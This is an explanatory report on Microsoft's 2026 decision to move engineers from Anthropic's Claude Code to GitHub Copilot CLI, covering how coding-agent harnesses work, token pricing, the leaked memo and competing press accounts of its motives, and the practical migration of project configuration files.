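# Microsoft's 2026 plan to move employees from Claude Code to GitHub Copilot CLI

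## The two coding tools and how Claude Code came into Microsoft

In May 2026 Microsoft told engineers in its Experiences + Devices division to stop using Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, by June 30. The replacement was GitHub Copilot CLI, a similar tool from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Experiences + Devices is responsible for Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface.

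Anthropic's AI models remained available in GitHub Copilot CLI, so an engineer could stop using Claude Code and still have Claude write the code.

### Fixing one failing test

Claude Code and Copilot CLI are both coding agents, which are AI systems that read files, edit code and run commands in several steps toward a goal the user sets. Code completion, the older kind of AI help, only suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Both agents run in a command-line interface (CLI), a window where programmers type instructions to the computer as text. Anthropic first offered Claude Code as a command-line tool, the form Copilot CLI resembles, but it now also runs in a desktop app, in code editors and in Slack.

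Suppose an engineer changes the code behind a login page, and one of the project's tests then fails. A test is a small program that checks whether other code gives the right result. The engineer opens the command line in the project's folder, starts the agent and types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might then run the tests to see which one fails, read the error message, and find and read the relevant files. It would then edit the code and run the tests again. If the test still fails, the agent uses the new error message to try again.

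So far the fix exists only in the engineer's copy of the project. The engineer can have the agent commit the fix, which records it in the project's history, and then open a pull request, a proposal to add it to the team's shared code. A colleague reads the proposal and, if satisfied, merges it. Because merged pull requests are easy to count, Microsoft's researchers later used them as a measure of output.

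The engineer also chooses how closely to supervise the agent. In one mode, Claude Code asks for approval before every file edit and command. In another, an automatic classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. Copilot CLI has a similar range, from approval of each action to an "autopilot" mode in which the agent works without stopping.

### The model and the harness

A language model such as Claude Opus or GPT-5.4 can do none of this alone, because it only receives and produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, does the rest. Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, describes this division of labor from inside the Microsoft team that builds the code editor VS Code.

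In the failing test example, the harness first puts together a prompt containing standing instructions, the engineer's request, a description of the project, and a list of tools the model may call, such as one for reading files and one for running commands. The model responds with short structured text naming the command tool and the command to run. The harness checks that text, runs the command, adds the command's output to the prompt, and sends the updated prompt back to the model. Kasper calls this a round. A single request can take many rounds, and the loop normally ends when the model's response contains no further tool call. Kasper compares the model to an engine and the harness to the car.

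Claude Code is a harness, the software through which an engineer uses a model. In the words of a programming lecture at UT Austin, "Claude Code names the harness; Claude Fable 5 names the model". Anthropic also sells access to its models to other companies, including GitHub, which connect them to their own harnesses. An engineer who loses Claude Code can therefore open Copilot CLI, use a command to switch to a Claude model, and continue the same work. In May 2026, Microsoft decided to drop Claude Code but not the Claude models.

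GitHub and Microsoft also helped customers use Anthropic's harness, even though Microsoft planned to move its own staff off Claude Code. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) was offering Anthropic's Claude coding agent on its website to anyone with a Copilot subscription, if the customer's administrator allowed it. On December 1, 2026, five months after the deadline for its own engineers, Microsoft published a guide for customers on running Claude Code with Claude models from Microsoft Foundry, the part of its cloud business that supplies AI models.

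But a model would presumably do worse in a harness that didn't suit it. Kasper's team writes different standing instructions for different models, even for different versions of Claude, and gives Claude one editing tool and OpenAI's GPT models another. To test its own harness, GitHub ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both Copilot CLI and Claude Code on five sets of programming tasks. Copilot CLI used fewer tokens (the units of text that determine the bill) with both models on all five sets. It completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code on some sets and slightly fewer on others, and GitHub attributes these differences to random variation between runs.

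GitHub sells one of these two products, so its results deserve some skepticism. The test conditions also differed from ordinary office work. Each agent got one prompt and no human guidance, with web access off and the model's reasoning effort set to medium. One of the five test sets, SWE-bench Verified, has a known flaw, which Kasper mentions: leading models could sometimes reproduce the correct fix from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the set after finding this. When that happens, the harness hardly matters, so a tie between two harnesses is less informative. Still, the tests are decent evidence that Claude works about as well on set tasks in GitHub's harness as in Anthropic's. They did not measure whether engineers work as well in GitHub's harness or would choose to use it.

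### Tokens and licenses

A token is the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. For Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Suppliers usually charge by the token, with a higher rate for output (what the model writes) than for input (what the harness sends), and a much lower rate for cached input (text the model has already processed and can reuse).

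Agents use far more tokens than an engineer's one-line request would suggest, because the harness resends the accumulated prompt on every round. A hypothetical fix for the failing test might take six rounds, with 20,000 input tokens per round and 3,000 output tokens in total. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the job would cost about 41 cents without caching. If the model can reuse the same 20,000 tokens after the first round, the cost falls to about 15 cents. These small sums add up when thousands of engineers each run an agent for much of the day on large bodies of code. The total also depends on the choice of model, since by late 2026 the Claude models on GitHub's list ranged from 10 cents to $10 per million input tokens.

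A license is an employee's authorization to use a tool. On Anthropic's current plan for large organizations, the customer pays a fee for each person who has access. That fee includes no usage, so the customer also pays for every token, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* Some older plans included a usage allowance in the fee, and a customer of Microsoft's size may well have its own terms. Each GitHub Copilot license comes with a monthly amount of credits, which GitHub values at one cent each and lets an organization pool among its staff. Beyond that amount, the organization pays by the token.

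GitHub introduced this system on June 1, 2026, the same month as the Microsoft division's deadline. Until then, it had counted "premium requests." Under the new system, GitHub charges the listed rate for each model, whichever company made it (GitHub, 2026).

Canceling a Claude Code license ends the access fee and the token charges that run through that tool. But if the engineer does the same work in Copilot CLI with the same Claude model, most of the token use moves there, and at list prices each token costs the same as before. For the plan to save money, Copilot CLI would have to use fewer tokens for the same work, engineers would have to choose cheaper models, or Microsoft would need better terms from Anthropic for Claude in Copilot than for Claude Code. Public price lists don't show whether Microsoft has such terms, since it owns GitHub and need not charge itself what it charges customers.

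### GitHub's answer to Claude Code

GitHub Copilot, the family of AI coding products that includes Copilot CLI, began as code completion inside an editor. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described what came next in a November 2026 podcast interview, reported in *'AI-first product building is unforgiving', says Satya Nadella* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, a rival code editor, built a strong agent, and Microsoft matched it. Claude Code then moved the work from the editor to the command line in 2025, and Microsoft had no immediate answer. Within about six months, Nadella said, the traditional editor had "kind of faded away".

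Chief executives rarely volunteer that a competitor caught them off guard, so Nadella's admission deserves some weight. He credited Anthropic's work on "their model", which he said "truly made the CLI the form factor". If the model was what made Claude Code good, Microsoft could hope to keep most of the benefit by using that model in its own command-line tool.

GitHub released Copilot CLI as a public preview in September 2025. The programmer Simon Willison, writing the same week, described it as "the same basic shape as Claude Code". In *GitHub Copilot CLI is now in public preview*, Willison (2025) noted that it used Claude Sonnet 4 by default and that users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5 by changing a setting. A week later, GitHub (2025) added the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a command for switching between models.

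On February 25, 2026, GitHub took Copilot CLI out of preview and made it available to every Copilot subscriber. By then the tool could draw up a plan for approval before changing any code, hand parts of a job to several specialized agents at once, and pass work to an agent in the cloud so that the engineer could use the command line for something else. GitHub (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 among the models, along with others from OpenAI and Google. It also said that an organization's administrators can control which models their staff may use, so Microsoft could withdraw its engineers' access to Claude through Copilot CLI without canceling the tool.

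Microsoft's engineers had access before February through a preview program, and by then many of them also had Claude Code.

### Claude Code inside Microsoft

Microsoft was an odd company to give its engineers Claude Code, because it owns GitHub and sells a competing coding tool, Copilot. It has also invested billions of dollars each in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) observed in March that both were pursuing Microsoft's traditional customers. BTW Media's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic forge landmark AI partnership* describes a November 2025 agreement in which Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft is also a large customer of Anthropic, which it paid for its engineers' use of Claude Code. It was still a large customer in October 2026, when Kanchwala's *Microsoft,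 Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* relayed a report that Microsoft had cut its planned spending by a third.

Microsoft's developer division adopted the Claude Sonnet 4 model in June 2025, and some months later Microsoft began to favor it for paying Copilot users. Claude Code followed in late 2025. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a paper by three Microsoft researchers, reports that particular divisions and individuals got access through a managed program, with a list of users that changed over time. According to the paper, wider use of both command-line tools took off inside the company around January 5, 2026.

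Tom Warren, who covers Microsoft for The Verge, made the rollout public later that month in a newsletter available as Digitpatrox's *Claude Code is suddenly everywhere inside Microsoft*. CoreAI, the engineering group under the former Meta executive Jay Parikh, had been testing Claude Code for some months. The week before the newsletter, Microsoft had asked its Experiences + Devices division to install the tool. The same division was told in May to stop using it. Warren's sources said the rollout involved thousands of employees. Microsoft was encouraging designers and project managers, including people who had never written code, to build prototypes with Claude Code. The teams behind Microsoft's Business and Industry Copilot products were allowed to use it on all of their code.

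Microsoft also expected its software engineers to use both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot and give feedback comparing them. Frank Shaw, the company's head of communications, presented this as routine, telling Warren that companies "regularly test and trial competing products" to understand the market. If Claude Code was there only for such a trial, ending its use would be unremarkable. Warren also called the programs pilots, but he saw them as a sign that Microsoft had more confidence in Anthropic's tools than in its own, and he thought Microsoft might one day sell Claude Code to its cloud customers.

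The two readings are compatible, and the January evidence is not enough to choose between them. A company can run a trial because it suspects the other product is better. But Microsoft invited thousands of people, including designers with no stake in which command-line tool wins, which is somewhat more than a comparison of two products requires. It looks more like Microsoft wanted its staff to use AI agents right away and gave them the one that people liked.

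Warren relied on unnamed sources, and some of the coverage that followed added little independent reporting. For instance, heise online's *Microsoft's unusual test* credits The Verge for its account. It also says Microsoft insisted that GitHub Copilot remained its primary coding tool. This may be a mistake, because in the statement Warren printed, Shaw used "primary" to describe OpenAI as Microsoft's partner and model supplier, and did not rank the coding tools. Better support for Warren comes from inside Microsoft, where Murphy-Hill and colleagues used company records to confirm that two large divisions, which they do not name, received broad access to Claude Code through the managed program.

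The researchers also describe uneven access to the two tools in the spring of 2026. Any Microsoft software engineer could try Copilot CLI, but Claude Code was limited to the two divisions and to individual license holders elsewhere. Some engineers had already lost their licenses by the time the researchers drew up their sample. The data ends on April 29, shortly before an internal announcement that most engineers would lose Claude Code in about a month. After that announcement, a fall in Claude Code use would have reflected company policy as much as engineers' preferences.

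## The internal memo and the press reports of May 2026

On May 14, 2026, Warren reported in his newsletter for The Verge that Microsoft had begun canceling most of its Claude Code licenses and that the deadline for the Experiences + Devices division was the end of June. He had seen an internal memo from Rajesh Jha, the executive vice president in charge of the division, and had talked to unnamed sources.

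Most of what other outlets published about the decision that month originated in this newsletter. It combined Jha's words, information from the unnamed sources, and Warren's interpretation of both, and later articles often did not distinguish among the three.

The reported scope of the cancellations changed as the story spread. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* referred to "most" licenses, but Windows Report's *Microsoft “Winding Down” Claude Code Use Internally* reported that Microsoft was canceling all of them. The accounts also differ on what "most" refers to. In the Fortune article *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, Angelo (2026) wrote of most of Microsoft's "direct" Claude Code licenses, which suggests the whole company. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI* limits the cancellations to Experiences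 + Devices. That is the only division for which the May coverage gave a deadline, although CoreAI and the Business and Industry Copilot teams also had Claude Code in January.

### The motives and who gave them

Five motives for the move circulated in May. The last appeared two weeks after Warren's newsletter, alongside a report by the technology news outlet The Information about AI models that Microsoft was training in-house.

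| Motive | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Having one command-line agent instead of two | Microsoft's official account, as The Decoder summarized it |
| Having a product that Microsoft can shape with GitHub | Jha, in the memo |
| Cutting operating expenses before the new fiscal year | Unnamed sources |
| Stopping Claude Code from undermining Copilot CLI | Warren, as his own reading |
| Relying less on outside suppliers of AI models | The Information, writing about Microsoft's own models |

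Only the first two come from Microsoft, which gave them to its staff, not the public. The day after Warren's newsletter, TechRadar noted in *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally* that the company had not publicly explained its reasons. A week later, Microsoft gave Fortune no comment.

### Jha's memo

Jha presented the use of two tools as a completed experiment. He wrote that Microsoft had offered both to "learn quickly, benchmark the tools in real engineering workflows" and find out what best supported its teams. He called Claude Code "an important part of that learning", but said Copilot CLI had given Microsoft "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub" to suit its own code repositories, workflows and security rules.

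Shaw had already described the experiment as a routine trial in January, so Microsoft did not make up that explanation in May to justify ending the experiment. A Microsoft spokesperson gave the same explanation to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers.

In the passage that outlets reprinted, Jha doesn't give a result for the experiment. He doesn't write that Copilot CLI performed better, cost less or pleased more engineers. The passage has an ellipsis right after the sentence about Claude Code, so he may have said more about the comparison there. As quoted, he argues that Microsoft can make Copilot CLI fit its needs, which could be true even if Claude Code was the better tool that spring. Warren reported that engineers preferred Claude Code, and Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* attributed this mainly to features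 that Copilot CLI lacked.

Jha's case is reasonable. If Microsoft's security staff wanted the agent to ask for approval before running a certain kind of command anywhere in the Windows code, Microsoft could have GitHub build that into Copilot CLI. It could only ask Anthropic to do the same in Claude Code, as a large customer but one of many. Jha's reason would also explain why Microsoft kept the Claude models, since the control he describes is over the harness, and Microsoft could have that control whichever company's model was running inside.

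Microsoft's wish for a single tool is harder to trace to Jha's words. The Decoder calls the official reason strategic consolidation. *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers*, a Miami Herald article from the financial site TheStreet, puts "toolchain unification" in quotation marks, as though Microsoft had used the phrase. It doesn't appear in the lines from the memo that the press reprinted. Both labels fairly describe telling engineers with two agents to use one, but they don't explain why Microsoft dropped the one the engineers preferred.

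### Money and popularity

According to The Decoder's summary, Warren's sources raised the issue of cost. Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30, so canceling the licenses by then would keep their cost out of the next fiscal year's operating expenses.

The June 30 date is weak evidence that cost was a motive. Large companies tend to set budgets and renew contracts by fiscal year, so Microsoft might choose that date to drop a tool for almost any reason. The sources' testimony is stronger evidence because they apparently cited cost directly, but readers can't tell how many sources there were or whether any had seen a budget. The spending figures that came out later are a better test.

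Warren's own explanation was that Claude Code, a rival's product that Microsoft had given its staff, had become "perhaps a little too popular" and had undermined Copilot CLI.

Other news from the same month makes that plausible. On May 18 MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Jay Parikh, whose division includes GitHub, had warned of a critical threat to the unit. According to the report, GitHub had struggled to respond to new competitors in AI coding, it had lost its lead, and outages had angered big customers. MT Newswires warns that its Market Chatter items may include rumor, so this is weaker evidence than a document. The Decoder and Windows Central also mention that Microsoft had considered buying Cursor, a rival code editor, before turning to other targets. If Microsoft was worried about its coding products, it had reason to mind that thousands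 of its own engineers were choosing a competitor's.

I think Warren and Jha describe largely the same motive, which Jha presented as an opportunity and Warren as a problem. GitHub can adapt Copilot CLI to Microsoft's needs only if Microsoft's engineers use it enough to discover what is missing. As long as they preferred Claude Code, many of the complaints GitHub needed to hear would go to Anthropic.

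Angelo used the phrase "too popular" to mean that heavy use of Claude Code was expensive. He wrote in Fortune that the scale of employees' use "is now prompting the firm to reverse course", under a headline about AI costing more than human employees. In Warren's version, the problem is that Copilot CLI loses users, which would be true even if Claude Code were free. Angelo stated the cost explanation as fact, though he cited only The Verge for the switch. His support for the headline was a remark by an Nvidia vice president about that executive's own team.

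### How the story hardened

As other outlets retold Warren's story, some guesses about motive were reported as findings. TechRadar wrote on May 15 that moving to a tool Microsoft owns "could realize huge cost savings". Ten days later, the Miami Herald article said the timing suggested that cost had played a role, and added that TechRadar had "confirmed" this. TechRadar's article, which was based on The Verge's report, had mentioned cost savings only as a possibility.

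The same article's headline attributes the message to Nadella, though Jha wrote it, and the article says Microsoft sent it on May 14, which is the date of Warren's newsletter. Windows Central describes Jha as "speaking to The Verge", which wrongly presents a leaked message to staff as a public statement.

The Next Web went furthest, declaring at the top of its article that the reason was "not strategy, but the bill". It conceded that Jha's reason was true, but argued that Microsoft could have given it at any time in the previous six months, so something else must have changed, and that was the cost.

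This argument doesn't work, because other things had also changed. Copilot CLI was in preview until February 25, and an earlier move would have forced thousands of engineers onto an unfinished product. By May, if The Information's reporting was right, the head of the division that includes GitHub was also warning that GitHub was in serious trouble. The Next Web gives no figure for Microsoft's Claude Code bill. Its detailed numbers come from Uber, which had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It also describes, without citing a source, someone in a Microsoft conference room comparing a Claude Code invoice with the plans for Copilot CLI.

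None of this makes the cost motive false. But half a dozen articles that repeat it are still one report from unnamed sources.

### The late-May report on a Microsoft coding model

On May 28, The Information's Aaron Holmes reported that Microsoft would unveil a set of its own AI models the following week at Build, its annual developer conference. One was a coding model meant to make GitHub Copilot more competitive after Cursor and Claude Code had eroded its early lead. Holmes cited one person with direct knowledge of the plans.

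The fifth motive is to rely less on outside suppliers. The accounts of the report don't show that Microsoft stated this as an aim, which would be strong evidence for it. Sophia, summarizing the report for Reuters the same day, wrote that Microsoft declined to comment. As background, she wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI had changed the terms of their partnership "to reduce reliance on each other", but she didn't attribute this to anyone at Microsoft.

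DigitalToday, a Korean news site, relayed more of The Information's report. It said that Microsoft can use OpenAI's models for free until 2032 and will then need its own models to avoid depending on costly outside suppliers. DigitalToday attributes this point to The Information itself, but it credits a source for the claim that Microsoft would promote the new models as cheaper though slightly weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference suggests that the need for independence was the reporters' analysis. That analysis may well be correct, but it isn't testimony about what Microsoft's executives wanted.

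Neither Sophia nor DigitalToday mentions employees giving up Claude Code. DigitalToday does discuss dependence on Anthropic, whose models had led Microsoft to raise Copilot's prices and limit its use. Microsoft would have had this problem with serving paying customers even if its own engineers had never used Claude Code.

Any connection between the new model and the staff switch is therefore an inference by readers or later writers. It is also incomplete, because an engineer who runs Claude inside Copilot CLI still depends on Anthropic for the model. The switch would reduce that dependence only if Microsoft then steered people toward other models, which is easier once everyone uses a tool whose model list Microsoft controls. Microsoft's contracts and its later handling of its own models are better evidence on this than anything published in May.

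Another report by The Information, *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*, suggests a further motive. Microsoft's leaders thought they could develop coding models from the code that the company's roughly 100,000 software engineers had written and were still writing. Microsoft wouldn't need to move its engineers to Copilot CLI to collect this code, because finished code ends up in its repositories whichever agent helped write it. A better reason to want engineers in Microsoft's own tool would be to record how they work with an agent, including the suggestions they reject. The report's opening describes only the code and doesn't mention the switch.

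### Confirmation from Microsoft's researchers

The best confirmation of the decision came in July, in the paper by Murphy-Hill and two colleagues, all Microsoft researchers who had the company's internal records. The internal announcement they mention gave most engineers about another month with Claude Code and directed them to Copilot CLI.

The researchers mention the decision only to explain why their data stops in April. They neither defend nor criticize it, which makes the remark more credible. They also don't say why Microsoft made it.

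Their account doesn't match Warren's exactly. June 30 was nearly seven weeks after his newsletter, and the announcement may have come before the newsletter, so "about a month" is a poor fit. The researchers may have been rounding loosely, or some engineers may have had an earlier deadline than Experiences + Devices. "Most engineers" also sounds broader than one division. Since engineers outside Jha's division had licenses too, I'd guess the cancellations went beyond his staff, though this isn't clear from the paper.

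Microsoft later acknowledged the policy to the press, at least in outline. In October, according to Kanchwala, a spokesperson said that the company had been directing staff to GitHub Copilot and that engineers were still free to pick other models. The spokesperson was responding to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*, which described Microsoft as working to cut its employees' use of Claude. That goal is broader than the one in Jha's memo because it covers the models as well as the harness. We can't determine from an October report whether Microsoft already had this broader goal in May or adopted it over the summer.

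### What a leaked memo can prove

Jha's memo is strong evidence that Microsoft gave the instruction and of how it explained the instruction to the people affected, but much weaker evidence of why Microsoft made the decision. Jha was writing to engineers who were about to lose a tool they liked, and any manager in that position would choose the reason the engineers were most likely to accept. A better-adapted product is easier to announce than a smaller budget or a worry about GitHub's reputation. The quoted lines don't mention money, but this is only weak evidence against the cost motive, because Jha might have left it out even if it was decisive.

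His reason could be true even though it was convenient. Microsoft owns GitHub and can shape Copilot CLI in ways it can't shape Claude Code. The memo doesn't show whether this advantage would have been enough to end the licenses if Claude Code had been cheap, or if Copilot had been well ahead of its rivals.

The memo may give only the reasons of Jha, who ran Experiences + Devices. If Microsoft was also canceling licenses in other divisions, someone above or alongside him probably took part in the decision, and that person's reasons could have been different. A finance executive might have agreed to June 30 to save money, Parikh to gain users for Copilot CLI, and Jha to get a tool that suited the Windows code.

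Budget papers or messages among the executives would be more direct evidence, but none appeared in the May coverage. What Microsoft did next is the other evidence to examine. If control of the harness was the main reason, GitHub should have been adapting Copilot CLI to Microsoft's code and security rules. If the main reason was money, Microsoft should also have been limiting its engineers' use of the expensive models or seeking a lower price for them.

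## How the switch was carried out: staff instructions and product records

Microsoft hasn't published a schedule for the move to Copilot CLI. Press reports and the July paper by Microsoft researchers give a few dates, and GitHub's product pages show what Copilot CLI offered at different points that year. This evidence covers the weeks before the deadline fairly well and the months after it poorly.

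### From the first withdrawals to the deadline

Microsoft had taken Claude Code away from some engineers before it announced anything. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call these engineers "retracted users" and excluded them, and everyone who still had a Claude Code license, from their study of who took up Copilot CLI. They don't report how many retracted users there were or why they lost access. Microsoft was revising the access list throughout the program, so some may have changed teams or stopped using the tool. The early withdrawals are therefore poor evidence that Microsoft had already decided to drop Claude Code.

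If the researchers and Warren are referring to the same announcement, the wider announcement came between late April, when the researchers' data ends, and Warren's newsletter of May 14. Engineers in Experiences + Devices therefore had between about seven weeks and two months to change tools. Some may have had less, since Angelo wrote on May 22 that Microsoft had reportedly begun canceling licenses, which may mean it cut people off in batches.

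During those weeks, engineers could report problems to GitHub as any customer could, by using the `/feedback` command in Copilot CLI or opening an issue in its public repository. Microsoft's staff may well have had a more direct way to reach the developers. The Decoder described the GitHub team as under pressure to catch up quickly, but no public record links a particular fix to a Microsoft engineer's complaint.

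There is also no public confirmation that access ended on June 30. The main later evidence is an October report by The Information, as summarized by Kanchwala. According to the summary, Microsoft's spending on Anthropic's technology for the year covers Claude Code, the Claude models in Copilot, and another model called Claude Mythos. Microsoft would have had Claude Code costs that year even if it had canceled every license on time, because thousands of employees used the tool in the first half. The summary also reports that the number of Claude Code users at Meta fell from about 60,000 to about 30,000. A similar count for Microsoft would largely settle whether access ended on time, but nobody has published one.

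The Microsoft spokesperson's remark in October that engineers could still pick other models doesn't settle it either, since Copilot CLI offers those models too.

Some employees will probably keep Claude Code. The researchers wrote that "most engineers" would lose their licenses, and Microsoft presumably needs a few people with access, if only to test the Claude Code guide it published for customers in December. Microsoft hasn't said which employees are exempt. CoreAI and the Business and Industry Copilot teams may have stopped using Claude Code in June or may still be using it.

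### Moving one project

Suppose the team behind the login page in the earlier example had used Claude Code since January. Its repository, the shared store of the project's code and history, now also contains instructions and settings for the agent. The switch requires work on those files, but the login code itself doesn't have to change. The engineer can keep using Claude inside Copilot CLI, though in June Microsoft barred its staff from using one Claude model there, as Kanchwala reported in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

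The team keeps its instructions for the agent, including how to build the project and which tests to run, in a file called `CLAUDE.md`. Copilot CLI also reads this file, so it carries over unchanged. A second `CLAUDE.md`, in the login folder, has rules for only that part of the code, and whether it carried over depended on the date. According to GitHub's documentation in April, the file had to be at the top level of the repository. By late July, GitHub also allowed it in subfolders and in Claude Code's own `.claude` folder. The change could have come before or after June 30, so an engineer who moved in May may have had to copy the login rules into the main file.

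Microsoft had asked its engineers to use both tools, so the repository may also contain a set of instructions written for Copilot. Copilot CLI combines all the instruction files it finds and has no general rule for which takes precedence. If one file has an instruction to run every test and another has an instruction to run only the relevant ones, the result is hard to predict, and the engineer has to find and remove the conflict. In Claude Code, a `CLAUDE.md` can also import personal notes from a file in the engineer's home folder, but Copilot CLI doesn't load such references, so the notes have to go into a personal Copilot file.

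The agent also reads bug reports from the team's tracker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Claude Code keeps a project's connections in `.mcp.json`. GitHub's May configuration reference lists the same file for Copilot CLI, so the connection should carry over, though the engineer will probably have to sign in to the tracker again. Copilot CLI keeps connections for personal use in a separate file, and the engineer has to set those up again.

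Permissions take more work to move. A team using Claude Code can store shared rules in the repository about which commands the agent may run. Copilot CLI saves each engineer's approvals on that engineer's own machine, so engineers who switch have to approve commands again. According to the same reference, Copilot CLI accepts only six kinds of shared setting from a repository, and a list of permitted commands is not one of them. It ignores anything else without warning, including any old rules a team pastes in.

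The team can instead write a hook, a small program that Copilot CLI runs before the agent uses a tool and that can block the action. A rule against deleting the test database would become a short script. Writing a script takes more work than adding a line to a list, but it can check things that a list can't. According to the May documentation, an engineer could turn these hooks off with a local setting, so they protect against the agent's mistakes more than against an engineer who wants to bypass them.

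Microsoft could shape Copilot CLI to its own security rules, as Jha argued, but Claude Code has hooks too, so Microsoft could have enforced a rule about one kind of command in either tool without asking Anthropic. Owning the harness helps with deeper changes, such as how the agent searches a very large codebase.

The team has also written a custom agent, which is a set of instructions for a specialized helper. This one reviews login code for security problems. According to GitHub's reference, Copilot CLI uses a different folder and file ending for custom agents than Claude Code does. The engineer can reuse the text, but should move and rename the file and check any tool names in it.

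The team's release routine is easier to move. Both products store such routines as "skills", which are folders containing an instruction file that the agent loads when needed. Copilot CLI still reads a project's skills from the `.claude` folder, which GitHub's *docs* call a legacy location. The engineer can copy personal skills over or add their old folder to the list of places Copilot CLI searches.

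The last item is a script that starts Claude Code every night to investigate failed tests. The engineer has to make it start Copilot CLI instead, change the options one by one because their names differ, and test the result. For example, to add an outside tool for a single session, Claude Code uses `--mcp-config`, whereas GitHub's *Command-line commands* lists `--additional-mcp-config`. Old Claude Code conversations do not carry over, and any stored information about a project's conventions in Copilot CLI has to come from new sessions.

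The move probably takes hours for a project of this size. Large repositories would take longer, although GitHub's *Copilot Configuration Basics* describes how each part of a repository can have its own agents, skills and connections while inheriting those of the folders above it. One person can also do much of the work for everyone by making a Copilot plugin that bundles connections, agents, skills and hooks. A repository can have Copilot CLI install the plugin automatically. Microsoft could have prepared one for the whole division, but it hasn't said whether it did.

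### Gaps before and after the deadline

Copilot CLI had most of Claude Code's main features well before the announcement. The February 25 release had planning, parallel agents, hooks, skills, plugins and a way to undo file changes (GitHub, 2026). It could also automatically compress a long conversation as it neared the model's context limit. *Every Build, Every Feature*, htekdev's list drawn from GitHub's change log, dates the first settings that a team could share through its repository to March 3.

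The gaps in Copilot CLI that The Decoder reported in May were therefore probably either smaller than a missing plan mode or related to how well the features worked. GitHub's dated notes show when some of the remaining features arrived.

| Feature in Copilot CLI | Date or status |
|---|---|
| Planning, parallel agents, hooks, skills, plugins, undo | Available by February 25 |
| Settings shared through a repository | March 3 |
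| Maximum reasoning effort for Claude models | June 5 |
| Guided setup of outside tools | June 23 |
| Control of a session from a phone or browser | Available by July 1 |
| Prompts that repeat on a schedule | Still experimental on June 9 |
| Command for a separate workspace and conversation | Experimental in August |
| Undo without Git | August |

The June 5 change to Copilot CLI was probably the most useful one for an engineer attached to Claude. It added the top reasoning effort setting for Anthropic's models, according to NewReleases' *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.60* (2026), a copy of GitHub's release notes. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, so until then an engineer could choose the same Claude model they had used in Claude Code and still get less thorough work from it.

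A release in late May had fixed a related problem. According to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.56*, the code review agent had always used one fixed model, but after the change it used the model the engineer chose for the session. The release also removed some redundant tools from the prompt to save tokens.

Many of the other changes fixed problems. Until June 1, some of the processes a command had started could keep running in the background after a user canceled it. On June 15, GitHub added guidance for people who couldn't sign in because of a company network problem, according to NewReleases' *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.63* (2026).

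Two useful Copilot CLI features were unfinished at the deadline. Engineers who run several agents on one project often give each its own working copy, called a worktree, so that the agents don't overwrite each other's changes. Claude Code could create one when it started. Copilot CLI didn't get a command to create a worktree and open a new conversation in it until the release GitHub (2026) described on August 7, and that command was experimental. Engineers could still make a worktree by hand, so this was more an inconvenience than an obstacle. The scheduling commands were available from June 2, but GitHub (2026) corrected its announcement a day later to clarify that they were experimental, and GitHub's *Releases* (2026) still listed them as experimental for June 9.

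GitHub released new versions of Copilot CLI quickly that June, but probably not because of the deadline. The version number went up by six between June 1 and June 15, or three a week, and then by a little over two a week until November 28, when Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed version 1.0.118-2. The faster pace in June may have been due to Microsoft's Build conference early that month, since companies like to have something to show at their own conferences.

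The release notes show little sign that GitHub adapted the tool to Microsoft's own code, although Jha's explanation would lead one to expect it. Many Microsoft engineers keep their code in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service separate from GitHub, and the company's researchers counted pull requests only there. NewReleases' *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.57* (2026) lists a June 1 change for repositories that use only Azure DevOps, which would have helped Microsoft's engineers but also any outside customer with the same setup.

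The biggest visible change before the deadline was a new interface on June 23, with tabs for a project's issues and pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot CLI open issues in new tab view* (2026), those two tabs appear when the engineer is working in a GitHub repository, so they were of little use to a team on Azure DevOps. This is only modest evidence against Jha's account, because Microsoft may have adapted the tool through internal plugins or hooks that wouldn't appear in public notes.

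Few complaints from engineers have been published. The May reports that engineers preferred Claude Code did not include a reply from GitHub about particular features. After an internal training day on coding agents, though, several engineers told Microsoft's researchers that they were moving toward Copilot CLI, and one had "left [Claude Code] behind". People who attend a training day and answer a survey about it are likely to be keener than average, and the researchers' paper doesn't say whether the respondents already knew that Claude Code was going away.

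### Designers and project managers

Microsoft had encouraged designers and project managers to try coding with Claude Code, but it's unclear what the company told them in May. Press accounts describe an instruction to engineers. If Microsoft canceled most licenses in the division, many of these employees presumably lost theirs. They would then have needed access to Copilot CLI, which a company's administrator has to enable for staff. The researchers confirm that every software engineer could try Copilot CLI, but they don't mention designers.

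The researchers' data don show how this group fared. Their study of who took up Copilot CLI covers only people with software engineering job titles, and their study of output covers only people who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before January 5. A designer who first wrote code with Claude Code later that month would be excluded from both.

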